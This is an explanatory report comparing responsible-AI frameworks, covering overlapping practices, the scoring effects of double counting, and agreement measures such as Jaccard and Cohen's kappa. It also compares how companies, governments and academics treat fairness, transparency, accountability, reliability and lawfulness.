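The questionnaire in *Responsible AI in the Global Context* divides the 44 practices behind the operational score into eight lists: human interaction (6 practices), data quality (6), fairness (5), environmental impact (5), reliability (6), transparency (4), accountability (7) and cybersecurity (5). Four practices appear in two lists each, with slightly different wording.

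| Practice | In one list | In another list | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Transparency: document design choices, data sources, intended uses and limitations | Accountability: publish documentation of the same four things | Only the accountability entry requires publication |
| Defence against attacks | Reliability: prevent adversarial attacks | Cybersecurity: carry out technical checks such as adversarial testing | The cybersecurity entry also covers data security |
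| Representative data | Data quality: check that the data represents the population where the system will operate | Fairness: collect data that represents the expected users | One is about checking data, the other about collecting it |
| User training | Human interaction: train users for their role and explain the system's limitations | Transparency: train users and other stakeholders in the system's intended uses and limitations | The transparency entry covers more people |

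For representative data and user training, the two versions are nearly the same. A bank that trains its loan officers to use a credit model, and explains what the model can't do, could claim both training entries. The two documentation entries are more like successive steps than duplicates, because a company can write about its model without publishing anything but has to write the material before publishing it.

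Four is a conservative count. The reliability list also includes red teaming, the human interaction list includes tests for misuse, and the cybersecurity list includes vulnerability assessments. One team could satisfy all three by spending a week looking for ways to make a chatbot fail. The fairness list includes giving auditors or the public access to a system's methodology and data sources, and a company that publishes thorough documentation has already done much of that.

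### The effect on scores

When all 44 practices apply, each one in full operation adds 100/44, or about 2.3 points, to a company's operational score. A company that documents its models and publishes the result gets credit for two practices, or about 4.5 points. If the four pairs were merged, 40 practices would remain and the same work would add 100/40, or 2.5 points.

A difference of two points hardly matters, but the effect adds up across pairs. A company that fully operates both versions of all four practices gets 8/44, or 18.2 points, for work that would earn 10 points if each pair were merged.

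Merging the repeated entries can change how companies rank. Suppose two companies each have 18 of the 44 practices in full operation. Both score 40.9, which puts them on the third of the model's five levels. One company's 18 practices include all eight repeated entries, and the other's include none. After merging, the first company has 14 of 40 practices and scores 35, which drops it to the second level. The other has 18 of 40, four more than the first, and scores 45.

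The effect is larger for companies that named few risks, because they answered questions about fewer practices. For a company that named only transparency and accountability, documenting and publishing would account for two of 11 practices, or 18.2 points, before merging and 10 points after.

Merging the documentation pair would lose information, though. A company that documents its models but keeps the documents private now gets 2.3 points, and one that publishes them gets 4.5. A single entry would either require publication, which would give the first company no points for its documents, or require only documentation, which would give both companies the same points. It would be better to merge only the other three pairs, which would leave 41 practices.

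These calculations are based only on the questionnaire. The effect on companies' actual scores depends on how many of them had both items in a pair fully in operation.

### Lawfulness without a list

Executives could select compliance and lawfulness as one of their company's risks, but none of the eight lists of practices was assigned to it, so a company that selected only that risk would not have been asked about any of the 44 practices.

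Only one of the 44, in the data quality list, mentions the law. It involves checking that data complies with all relevant laws and that people have consented to its use where necessary. Lawfulness therefore makes up at most 1/44 of the score for a company that named every risk.

The questions on buying AI include two more legal checks. One is whether the supplier's system complies with new AI regulation. The other, on the legal origin of training data, largely repeats the check in the data quality list. A chief lawyer who wanted to assess the company's legal compliance would have to pick out these answers one by one.

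### Measuring how far two lists overlap

Counting shared practices is enough for one pair of lists, but comparing several pairs takes a measure that allows for their length. The usual choice is the Jaccard index, which the botanist Paul Jaccard devised to compare the plants growing in different places:

Jaccard index = items in both lists ÷ different items in the two lists together

The index runs from 0, when the lists share nothing, to 1, when they are identical. Transparency has four practices and accountability has seven. If documentation counts as one shared practice, the two lists contain ten different practices, so the index is 1/10, or 0.10. The index is also 0.10 between reliability and cybersecurity, and between data quality and fairness. It is 1/9, or 0.11, between human interaction and transparency.

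The index compares only two lists at a time, so these low values don't show that half of the transparency list (documentation and user training) also appears elsewhere in the questionnaire.

The index also understates overlap when one list is much shorter than the other. Suppose a framework has two practices under explainability and ten under transparency, and both explainability practices are among the ten. The index is only 2/10, or 0.20, although the explainability list adds nothing. Dividing the number of shared practices by the length of the shorter list instead gives 2/2, or 1, which shows that one list contains the other.

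Both calculations depend on the assessor's judgment about which practices are the same. An assessor who thinks that documenting and publishing are separate practices would get an index of 0 for transparency and accountability. The index is therefore most useful when the same people apply the same rule throughout, for example to check whether revising a framework made its categories more distinct.

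### Measuring whether two people sort the same way

Overlapping categories also make it likely that two assessors will file the same practice differently. The obvious check is to have both sort the same items and calculate how often they agree. However, they would agree on some items even if they sorted at random. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

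A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

Suppose two assessors each sort the same 20 practices into transparency and accountability, with ten under each heading. They agree on 16 of the 20, so observed agreement is 0.80. The chance that both would pick transparency at random is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and the same is true for accountability, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.60.

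Now suppose that each assessor puts only two practices under transparency and 18 under accountability, but they choose different practices for transparency. They still agree on 16 of the 20, the same 80% as before, but they don't agree on any example of transparency. Chance agreement is now (0.1 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.9), or 0.82, because two people who put nearly everything under accountability will usually match. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about −0.11.

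*The ethical PROMISE NFR dataset* (Bittal and Sweta, 2026) labels 3,677 software requirements using nine ethical categories, some of them closely related, such as transparency and accountability or fairness and bias. Two annotators who reviewed the labels agreed 80% of the time, with a respectable kappa of 0.62. However, one agreed with the dataset's reference labels much more closely (kappa 0.91) than the other did (0.56). Any classifier trained on the dataset will therefore reflect the first annotator's idea of the categories much more than the second's.

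The basic form of kappa requires each item to go into only one category. If a practice can have several labels, assessors can treat each label as a yes-or-no decision and calculate kappa for it separately. This is also more informative. If two assessors get 0.9 for privacy and 0.3 for accountability, they know to rewrite the definition of accountability.

A high kappa doesn't mean the categories are good. Two colleagues who file every document under transparency will agree perfectly, even about a document that only names the person in charge and so fits better under accountability.

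### How researchers sorted 791 measures

The same problem arises with measures of a system's qualities. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) sorted 791 measures from 257 computing papers by eleven dimensions, which they call principles: fairness, transparency, privacy, trust, freedom and autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), solidarity, dignity, sustainability and responsibility. The list comes from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines and has no separate entry for reliability or lawfulness.

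The team searched two large collections of computing research, the ACM Digital Library and the publications of the engineering association IEEE, for papers from January 2017 to August 2023. They tried 108 search queries and kept 22, which found 1,677 papers. They added 310 from reference lists, some from as early as 2011, and 40 that three experts recommended. At least two researchers screened each title and abstract, and the lead author settled disagreements. The team then read 593 in full. They kept peer-reviewed papers with a measure for at least one of the eleven dimensions, but left out measures for machines with bodies, such as self-driving vehicles.

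A companion paper, *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* (Rismani, Davis and colleagues, 2025), explains the sorting in more detail. The team filed each measure under the dimension its source paper connected it with, and tried to describe it as that paper did. This minimizes the influence of the team's own opinions, but it means that the same formula can appear under different headings.

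A formula's category depends on what people use it for. The Hellinger distance, for example, measures how much two distributions differ. One paper applied it to image classification, and the dataset lists that use under both responsibility and non-maleficence. Another paper used it to compare a music service's recommendations with what a user had listened to before, for instance by the gender of the artists. The team linked that use to the harm of serving some groups worse than others.

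Only 23 of the 791 measures (2.9%) have more than one dimension, in combinations such as transparency with trust, fairness with privacy, and dignity with fairness. The actual overlap between dimensions could be much larger, because someone who proposes a new fairness metric has little reason to mention that it might also be relevant to dignity, and under the team's rule the measure then counts only as fairness.

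Even this small number of double labels complicates the statistics. *Measuring What Matters* gives transparency 21.1% of the measures and trust 10.6%, while the companion paper gives them 20.5% and 10.3%. *Measuring What Matters* probably divided by the number of measures, and the companion paper by the number of labels. If the 23 measures with more than one label have two each, there are 814 labels, and dividing the 167 transparency measures and 84 trust measures by 814 gives the companion paper's figures.

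The team also sorted the measures by the part of the system they assess, and these categories overlapped much more than those based on values. The counts for data, model, output and user interaction add up to 1,119, so a large share of the 791 measures must assess more than one part.

Neither paper reports a kappa or any other figure for agreement between the sorters. Two researchers independently assigned types of harm to the first 100 measures, then discussed their differences and reached a consensus. They sorted the rest together, with the lead researcher handling most of them. The team says it used training, joint review and discussion of uncertain cases when assigning dimensions. These precautions are sensible, but without an agreement figure for the first 100 measures, it is hard to know whether another team would have sorted the measures the same way. The researchers acknowledge that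 some of their choices were subjective.

### Where there are few measures

Measures are very unevenly spread across the dimensions.

| Dimension | Measures | Share of the 791 | Where they concentrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% | 87.5% assess the model or its output |
| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% | 67.7% assess the model or its output |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% | 63.4% assess the data or input |
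| Trust | 84 | 10.6% | 96.4% assess users' interaction with the output |
| The other seven together | 79 | 10.0% | 62.0% assess users' interaction with the output |

Responsibility, the dimension closest to accountability, is one of the seven dimensions that share 79 measures. This is unsurprising, since a computer scientist can't use a model's outputs to calculate who is accountable for it.

The team searched only computing research, so the figures may leave out measures of dignity or responsibility from law and the social sciences. The most recent papers are from 2023, so newer measures are missing too.

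Of the four main parts of a system, the data or input has the fewest measures, at 16.2%. Measures of a full system are rarer still, and most concern sustainability, where 15 of 17 measures cover things like a system's total energy use. Rismani and colleagues see this as a serious gap because harm can come from the way the parts interact. For example, an accurate model can still do damage if its users trust it too much. The team found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one part to harm that users later experienced.

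An assessor who files a measure correctly still needs to know what result is good enough, but only 213 of the measures (27%) came with an explicit criterion. A familiar rule of thumb for fairness is that the selection rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group. Under this rule, an employer that invites 50% of male applicants to interview would need to invite at least 40% of female applicants. Some transparency criteria, such as "good explanations should be stable", leave the assessor to decide how stable.

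### One dimension for each category

In *Responsible AI Question Bank*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, used a stricter rule to try to prevent overlap. Their question bank is a tool for assessing the risks of AI projects. They extracted 382 questions from five sources: NIST's framework, the EU expert group's checklist, Microsoft's impact assessment, and assessments by the Canadian and New South Wales governments. Merging questions on similar topics cut the total to 293. After trials, revisions and the addition of questions from the EU AI Act and the ISO/IEC 42001 standard, the bank has 245.

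The bank uses Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles as its dimensions and divides them into 26 categories. Each category belongs to exactly one dimension. But every question also has a level, a stage of development and a source. The levels are for different readers:

1. Executives might consider whether all users can understand the system's results.
2. Managers might consider whether the team designed the system to be interpretable from the start.
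3. Developers might consider whether they looked for the simplest and most interpretable model possible.

An assessor can start with the broad questions and go into detail only where the answers are worrying.

Assigning each category to only one dimension makes the question bank easy to navigate, but it separates some related subjects. Four questions on appealing a decision are under contestability and two on redress are under accountability, though a company setting up a complaints office would need all six. Data quality is a category under privacy and security, but it also comes up in the reliability questions on system performance.

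The dimensions also differ in size. Accountability has 57 questions, partly because the team added 22 from ISO/IEC 42001, while contestability, which covers people's ability to challenge a decision, has four. If a company averaged its answers, as in the Stanford and Accenture survey, accountability would make up 23% of the total and contestability less than 2%, largely because the bank's sources had so little about contestability.

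The question bank has no dimension for lawfulness, but the team identified 21 requirements for high-risk systems in the EU AI Act and matched each to one or more questions. A requirement for technical specifications, for instance, might match questions about explaining the system, documenting its decisions and making its outputs accessible. A compliance officer can therefore use the matches to compile a legal checklist, even though the categories weren't designed for this.

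The checklist's scoring is less convincing. Each "yes" earns one point, and only 21 points count as full compliance. Below that, users choose their own threshold between "partial compliance" and "non-compliant". A hospital that met 20 requirements but had no human oversight would be rated partially compliant, even if the Act required that oversight and the hospital was breaking the law.

CSIRO's researchers tried the question bank on eight scientific projects with an AI component. Its range was useful; the head of a drug discovery project, for example, had not considered who owned the chemical formulas in university collections until the interview. But participants thought that there were sometimes too many questions and that some did not apply to early-stage projects, so the team labelled the questions by stage of development.

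### Sorting by stage of development

Newman's *A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the University of California, Berkeley, arranges 150 properties of trustworthy AI by stage of the system's life cycle and connects them to NIST's characteristics. A team that is about to collect data can look up the properties that matter at that stage without reading the full list, and see which NIST characteristics each one relates to.

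Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, an MIT-led project, tested several ways of sorting before choosing one. They collected 831 practices for reducing AI risks from 13 documents by governments, standards bodies and researchers. They tried grouping them by stage of risk management, by stage of the system's life cycle, by who carries them out, by the risk they address, and by whether they change the technology or people's behaviour. A mixture of life-cycle stage and the split between technology and behaviour fitted the most practices. After three rounds of revision, they had four categories with 23 subcategories:

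- governance and oversight
- technical and security
- operational process
- transparency and accountability

Of the 831 practices, 815 (98%) fit into the categories. The 16 that did not fit included "safety culture" and "avoiding hype", which are hard to write down as specific actions.

A scheme can cover nearly everything and still have categories that overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that testing and auditing, their largest subcategory, overlaps with risk management, safety engineering and access for outside researchers. All 13 documents mention risk management but disagree on what it includes, so some of the confusion comes from the documents themselves.

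The 98% figure also comes from a generous test, since the team designed the categories around these same practices. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) examined how organisations responded to real AI incidents, and added four categories and nine subcategories to the MIT-led scheme. Policy documents evidently leave out some of what organisations do after an incident.

Saeri and colleagues tried using large language models to extract practices from documents and found that the models sometimes invented, combined or left out practices. The models were more helpful for suggesting categories, because a person reviewed every suggestion. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but they can't resolve an ambiguous definition and can only apply one reading of it more consistently.

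### What each remedy costs

These schemes and the earlier frameworks suggest four ways to deal with overlap. The table shows how each would handle user training, which the Stanford and Accenture questionnaire lists under both human interaction and transparency.

| Remedy | What happens to user training | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One main category with cross-references | It stays under human interaction, and the transparency list refers to it | The choice of main category changes both scores |
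| Several labels | It becomes one entry with both labels | More decisions, and a risk of counting it twice |
| Merged categories | Human interaction and transparency become one category | A good result can hide a bad one |
| Sorting by harm or stage | It goes under overreliance on AI, or under deployment | No separate result for transparency, and new overlaps |

Cross-references, which Japan's ministries use for some duties, are the simplest way to prevent double counting in a total score, because each practice is listed in only one place. They work less well for single-dimension scores. A company that trains its users but does nothing else for transparency has one of the four practices on the transparency list, so it would score 25 for that dimension. If user training moved to the human interaction list, the company would have none of the three remaining transparency practices and would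 score 0, even though its practices hadn't changed.

If practices can carry several labels, user training can count towards both dimensions it supports. The overall total must still count each practice only once to avoid double credit. Labelling also takes more work. Sorting 40 practices into eight lists takes 40 decisions, but checking each practice against eight labels takes 320. People will miss some labels, as Australia's National AI Centre did when it left the fairness tag off its guardrail on testing.

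Merging works much better for duplicate practices than for whole dimensions. To remove all four overlaps in the questionnaire, the researchers would have to combine reliability with cybersecurity, data quality with fairness, and human interaction with both transparency and accountability, reducing eight lists to four. One of those lists would contain 15 practices, from safety filters to third-party audits, and a score for it would mean very little.

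Sorting by harm is attractive because it starts from what happens to people. The team behind the 791 measures also sorted them by five types of harm. This made almost no difference for some dimensions. For example, 95.5% of the privacy measures stayed together under a new label, interpersonal harm. For fairness, it created new borderline cases. A model that makes more mistakes about women than men might deny them loans, give them a worse service or reinforce a stereotype. The same measure can apply to each of these harms, so the team again relied on how the source paper had presented it. Practices are even harder to sort by harm because, as Saeri and colleagues found, many documents don't specify which risks a practice is meant to reduce.

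Sorting practices by stage suits the people who build a system, since they need to know what to do next. But monitoring for bias, keeping records and testing for attacks continue through several stages, so a regulator checking whether the system was fair would have to gather evidence from each stage.

For a company scorecard, allowing several labels per practice is probably best, provided that the total counts each practice once. The company would merge duplicates, such as the two entries on user training, but keep entries separate where one requires more than the other, such as publishing information rather than only documenting it. It could also add a label for lawfulness so that its lawyers could find every legal check in one search. The extra work is manageable if two people first label a small sample independently, calculate kappa for each label, and rewrite the definitions they disagree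 about before labelling the rest.

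## How company, government and academic frameworks differ

It is hard to predict a responsible AI framework's dimensions from who wrote it, because companies, governments and academics all tend to include fairness, transparency and accountability. They differ more on the law and on what they mean by the headings they share.

### Seventeen frameworks in one table

The table compares 17 of the frameworks described so far. "Own" means an entry's heading names the dimension or something very close to it, such as robustness for reliability. Joint headings count too. "Inside" means the framework covers the dimension under another heading, sometimes only in part. "Condition" means the framework omits lawfulness from its list because obeying the law is a condition of everything on it.

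| Framework | Type of author | Reliability | Fairness | Transparency | Accountability | Lawfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montréal Declaration | Academic | Inside | Own | Inside | Own | Absent |
| AI Index, 2026 | Academic | Own | Own | Own | Own | Inside |
| Stanford and Accenture model | Academic and company | Own | Own | Own | Own | Own, but undefined |
| EU expert group | Mixed, appointed by a public body | Own | Own | Own | Own | Condition |
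| UNESCO | Intergovernmental | Inside | Own | Own | Own | Inside |
| NATO, 2021 | Intergovernmental | Own | Own | Inside | Own | Own |
| Japan's guidelines | Government | Inside | Own | Own | Own | Condition |
| Australia's guardrails, 2024 | Government | Inside | Inside | Own | Own | Inside |
| UK AI Playbook | Government | Inside | Inside | Own | Inside | Own |
| US Executive Order 13960 | Government | Own | Inside | Own | Own | Own |
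| US Defense Department, 2020 | Government | Own | Own | Inside | Own | Condition |
| NIST | Government | Own | Own | Own | Own | Inside |
| KPMG, 2026 | Company | Own | Own | Own | Own | Inside |
| Microsoft | Company | Own | Own | Own | Own | Absent |
| AWS, list of eight | Company | Own | Own | Own | Inside | Absent |
| IBM | Company | Own | Own | Own | Absent | Absent |
| Google, 2025 | Company | Inside | Inside | Absent | Inside | Inside |

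Some cells could reasonably have been filled in differently. The UK's "open and collaborative" counts here as transparency, and AWS's governance entry covers only part of accountability. IBM treats governance as separate from its dimensions.

Fairness, transparency and accountability each have their own entry in 13 lists, though not the same 13. Reliability has its own entry in 11 lists, and lawfulness in only four.

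Companies and public bodies differ most clearly in how their frameworks treat the law. Of the eight lists by governments and intergovernmental bodies, three have an entry for it, three cover it inside other entries, and two treat it as a condition. None of the five companies has an entry for it, and Microsoft, AWS and IBM do not cover it in any of their dimensions.

Public bodies also give accountability its own entry more often (seven of eight, compared with two of five companies). Companies more often list reliability separately (four of five, compared with four of eight public bodies). These samples are too small to prove much. Counting AWS's governance entry as accountability, for instance, would raise the companies' total to three of five.

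Each type has exceptions. The four public lists with an entry for reliability are all American or military, and look more like company lists than Japan's or UNESCO's do. Three government lists (Australia's, the UK's and the US executive order) have no separate entry for fairness. The two purely academic lists disagree on three of the five dimensions, while the AI Index, which comes from a university, has exactly the same row as NIST, a government agency, and KPMG, a consulting firm.

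Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, similarly compared four academic papers, eight government frameworks and six company ones. All eight government frameworks covered fairness, robustness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety. All six company frameworks covered fairness and privacy, but only five covered transparency, five accountability, four robustness and four safety. Baker and Xiang counted an idea mentioned within another entry the same as one with its own entry, which helps explain why every government framework covered all six. Their company results are also dated because they used Google's old principles.

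They didn't list lawfulness as a principle, although they defined responsible AI partly as compliance with legal standards. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI*, a later academic survey by Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues (2025), lists the same six key principles and also omits lawfulness. Academics seem to omit it easily when they condense other people's frameworks, perhaps because so many of those frameworks don't list it.

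### Larger collections of principles

Several teams have compared much larger sets of documents by type of author. Most of the documents date from 2016 to 2019, before generative AI became popular, so the results describe an earlier period.

Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, used software to search 27 sets of principles. Thirteen came from universities, non-profit groups and similar bodies, four from governments and ten from companies. The researchers chose keywords for each of ten topics and used a language model of the time to find words with similar meanings. They marked a topic as covered if any of its words appeared in a document.

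Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 AI ethics documents and grouped their contents under eleven principles. Nineteen of the documents came from companies, 18 from government agencies and nine from academic and research institutions. Fjeld and colleagues (2020) analysed 36 documents and found eight themes, according to *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. They included only official documents that represented an organisation's views and had relatively senior authors.

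*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) is the most careful comparison by type of author. It covers 54 documents from public bodies, 26 from companies and 32 from non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Two people scored each document on 25 topics, giving 0 if a topic was missing, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantive discussion, and spent more than 40 hours resolving their disagreements.

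In the largest collection, *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) sorted the contents of 200 documents from 37 countries into 17 principles. Team members divided the reading, and then one person reviewed all of it to keep the sorting consistent.

### What each type of author emphasised

The larger collections show the same pattern on law. More than half of the public-sector documents that Schiff and colleagues read discussed at least one law in detail and applied it to AI. About a third of the NGO documents and a fifth of the company documents did so.

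Company documents also covered fewer topics, averaging 12 out of 25, compared with 15.5 for NGOs and 16.6 for public bodies. Length probably explains some of this gap, because company documents averaged 14 pages and the others around 40. All three types scored similarly for depth on the topics they did cover. But this comparison favors short documents, since a single clear sentence in a one-page code could earn full marks.

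Companies gave relatively high priority to bias, transparency and consent, which they can present as problems with technical solutions. Jobin and colleagues similarly found that companies mostly proposed technical measures to achieve transparency, while data protection offices and non-profit groups were the main supporters of audits. A bank and a regulator could therefore both list transparency when the bank plans to add a feature to its app and the regulator plans an inspection.

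Public bodies paid more attention to jobs and economic growth. NGOs covered accountability, misinformation and hostile uses of AI more than companies did, which fits many NGOs' role as watchdogs.

Some findings that seem to contradict each other could both be correct, because the studies group principles differently. Zeng and colleagues found that companies mentioned security and privacy less than other authors did. Corrêa and colleagues found that companies' most common principle was reliability, which 87.5% of them mentioned, but their reliability category included safety, security and trustworthiness. A company that promised "trustworthy AI" without mentioning security could count towards the second result but not towards security in the first.

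Among the 200 documents Corrêa and colleagues reviewed, transparency was the most common principle in those from governments (89.5%) and fairness in those from civil society groups (88.2%). They report only the leading principle for each type of organisation, so the figures don't show how much the types differ. Companies, for example, may mention transparency almost as often as governments do.

Zeng and colleagues' finding that governments mentioned accountability less than academics did is also hard to reconcile with the 17 frameworks. They studied only four government documents, two of which were early drafts from the same Japanese ministry. Japan's current guidelines have an entry for accountability.

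There is even less evidence on academics. Zeng and colleagues grouped universities with non-profit bodies, and Schiff and colleagues counted them as NGOs. Corrêa and colleagues did separate them, and they associate academics with long-term risks, such as AI that escapes human control. Their figure is 66%, but only about three of the 200 documents were mainly concerned with such risks, so it probably means that two of those three came from academics.

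### Why researchers count different numbers of principles

These five teams read many of the same documents, and each produced between eight and 25 categories. The table compares where they put three common subjects.

| Study | Documents | Categories | Safety | Explainability | Obeying the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 27 | 10 | Separate from security | In transparency | No category |
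| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 11 | In avoiding harm, with security | In transparency | Mostly in avoiding harm and privacy |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 8 | Joined to security | Joined to transparency | No category |
| Schiff and colleagues | 112 | 25 | Joined to reliability | Separate | Scored apart from the 25 topics |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 17 | Joined to reliability, security and trustworthiness | Joined to transparency | In accountability |

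The number of topics depends largely on what the researchers were looking for. Schiff and colleagues were looking for disagreement, so they kept related topics such as bias and inequality separate. They note that most earlier researchers were looking for agreement and condensed their material into five to ten core topics. Floridi and Cowls, for example, reduced 47 principles to five. Corrêa and colleagues kept a separate principle only if more than ten documents mentioned it and it did not fit into another category.

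The sorting rules also affect the percentages. If an insurer's code of conduct lets customers appeal against a decision, Jobin and colleagues would count this under justice and fairness, because they put remedies there. Many frameworks would put it under accountability. Some of the 68 documents in which they found justice and fairness may therefore have been counted only because they include a complaints procedure.

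How much frameworks appear to agree also depends on which documents a review includes. Fjeld and colleagues found fairness in all 36 of their documents, while Jobin and colleagues found no principle shared by all 84 of theirs. The larger collection included reports on narrower subjects, such as AI and privacy, which had less need to cover every principle.

Keyword searches can conflate different uses of the same word. Zeng and colleagues point out that "race" can refer to an arms race or to racial discrimination. The uses of "transparency" are harder to separate, because some writers want it to check that a decision was fair and others want it to find out why a system failed.

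### Newer reviews and a new index of countries

More recent reviews focus less on counting principles. *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles*, a 2026 paper, notes that the number and content of principles differ by country, think tank and company. It also reports that detailed guidelines for putting principles into practice began to appear after 2020. But Reyes-Cruz and colleagues see a contradiction between the growing number of frameworks and the continuing demand for ones that people can act on.

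*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or otherwise worked with people in the AI industry. Awareness of responsible AI has grown, the work has become more routine, and companies use more toolkits and guidelines. But staff often lack training and organisational support, and the tools often don't suit the products they are building. A company's framework could therefore describe fairness very well even if its product team doesn't know how to test for it.

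About 80% of the studies in the review included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. The review also leaves out studies that covered only public sector developers, so it can't show whether civil servants put their principles into practice any better.

Countries need a different set of dimensions again. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, assess them on five:

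- inclusion and diversity
- ethics and sustainability
- labour and skills
- trust and safety
- AI use in public service

For each dimension, the researchers examine government policy, the involvement of civil society groups, and wider conditions such as cybersecurity. A country loses points if its government uses AI systems that pose unacceptable risks.

The usual dimensions of company frameworks are much smaller parts of this index. Fairness and transparency are two of its 38 indicators, both under ethics and sustainability. Accountability is more spread out, with remedies under trust and safety and the disclosure of government algorithms under public service. Reliability has no indicator of its own. Lawfulness means something different for a country, because its government can write the rules that a company has to follow. The index therefore covers whether a country has policies on AI and,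 as one of the wider conditions, the rule of law.

Adeleke and colleagues also match their indicators to UNESCO's ten principles. Each indicator belongs to only one dimension of the index, but some match more than one UNESCO principle. The indicator for transparency and explainability matches UNESCO's principle of that name and its principle of responsibility and accountability. The AI literacy indicator matches the principles of sustainability and of awareness and literacy.

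### What the public and AI practitioners value

Frameworks might also differ because the people who write them have different values. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) tested part of this idea in the United States in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*. They surveyed 743 people chosen to match the census, 755 crowdworkers (who do small paid online tasks such as labelling data) and 175 people who work on AI. Removing people who failed attention checks left 516, 607 and 140 respectively.

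Respondents picked the five most important of 12 values. In the census sample, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. AI practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the census sample did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. Crowdworkers made choices similar to the census sample's, although fewer of them chose accountability.

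The practitioners favored fairness only relative to other values. Respondents also rated seven of the values one at a time for particular systems, such as one that predicts whether a bank's customers will repay their loans. Practitioners gave lower ratings than the public on average, and after adjustment for demographics, their ratings were slightly lower even for fairness.

All three groups put privacy ahead of performance and safety ahead of transparency. They had more trouble choosing between fairness and performance. Overall, respondents preferred performance for medical diagnosis and film recommendations, and fairness for bank loans and advertising. A framework that always ranked one above the other would go against many people's judgement in some of these cases.

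The researchers estimate that political leaning explains about 27% of the difference over fairness. About 52% of the practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the census sample. The practitioners also included fewer women and far fewer Black respondents, two groups that rated the values as more important. This explains about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings.

The survey's categories also overlapped. Its explanation of safety began, "A safe AI system performs reliably and safely", so some of the support for safety may be support for reliability. The researchers left out trust because it overlapped with transparency and accountability. They also did not offer lawfulness as a choice, so the survey can't show whether the public would mind its absence from company lists.

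These preferences probably don't explain much of what companies publish. Most of the practitioners answered an open call on Twitter, and there is no reason to think many of them write company frameworks. The five company lists also don't match the practitioners' choices very well. Four have an entry for reliability, which is close to performance, a value the practitioners rated lower, and none has an entry for dignity or solidarity. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) uses interviews with people who build AI agents to examine their reasoning, which the survey could not do in much depth.

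### Authors who belong to more than one type

The division into companies, governments and academics is rougher than it looks in the table. The Stanford and Accenture model has authors from a university and a company, a Facebook researcher helped to write the Montréal Declaration, and the EU's expert group included members from industry, universities and civil society.

Researchers who sort documents by author need a rule for such cases. Schiff and colleagues classified a document by the first organisation named on it and counted universities as NGOs. By that rule, the Stanford and Accenture model would be an NGO framework. Zeng and colleagues put the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies, in the same group as universities and non-profits. Jobin and colleagues found four documents that belonged to more than one category and another four that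 they could not classify.

In a large collection, a few debatable classifications matter little. Schiff and colleagues moved a small number of organisations to other types, and their main results barely changed. The table of 17 frameworks is less robust. Moving the Stanford and Accenture model to the company group would give companies their only entry for lawfulness, although that entry has no definition.

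Research on frameworks also comes partly from companies. Five of the nine people who wrote the review of industry studies worked at Microsoft Research, as did two of the four who surveyed the public and AI practitioners. Microsoft has its own framework, but that is no reason to dismiss the findings, many of which are unflattering to the industry.

### Audience, legal power and self-interest

The remaining differences could come from who a framework is for, what legal power its author has, and what the author stands to gain.

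There is good evidence that audience matters, because the same author often writes different lists for different readers. Australia's AI Ethics Principles have separate entries for reliability and fairness, but the same government's guardrails put both inside other entries, a difference that the type of author can't explain. Audiences also varied widely in the larger collections. Of the 84 documents Jobin and colleagues reviewed, 24 addressed the issuer's own members, staff or similar insiders, and 27 addressed several groups at once.

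Audience also helps explain why governments write more about jobs. A government answers to everyone who might lose work, while a company may think mainly of its shareholders and customers. A dimension for labour and skills makes more sense in an index of countries than in a test of one product.

It explains the treatment of law less well. The UK AI Playbook and Microsoft's principles both guide an organisation's own staff, but only the UK list has an entry for lawfulness. Legal power explains this difference better. Public bodies make rules, and courts can overturn decisions that exceed those bodies' powers, so the law is hard for them to ignore. A company might see no need to promise that it will obey the law.

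But an organization's power to make binding rules doesn't determine how its framework treats the law. Neither the EU's expert group nor NATO has that power, yet NATO's list has an entry for lawfulness and the expert group's does not. Governments that have the power often don't use it, and only 18.7% of the government documents that Corrêa and colleagues studied proposed legally binding rules.

Company frameworks may also reflect self-interest, although this is harder to prove. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises a paper by Schiff and colleagues, which found that most company documents favoured self-regulation as a way to avoid stricter rules. Some of the wording in company frameworks also looks self-serving. Baker and Xiang report that Samsung promises transparency only where it does not compromise the company's competitiveness, which leaves Samsung to decide when customers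 get an explanation.

Omissions are harder to interpret. A company that leaves unemployment off its list may want to avoid the cost of dealing with it, or may believe that is the government's job. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation's motives are difficult to assess.

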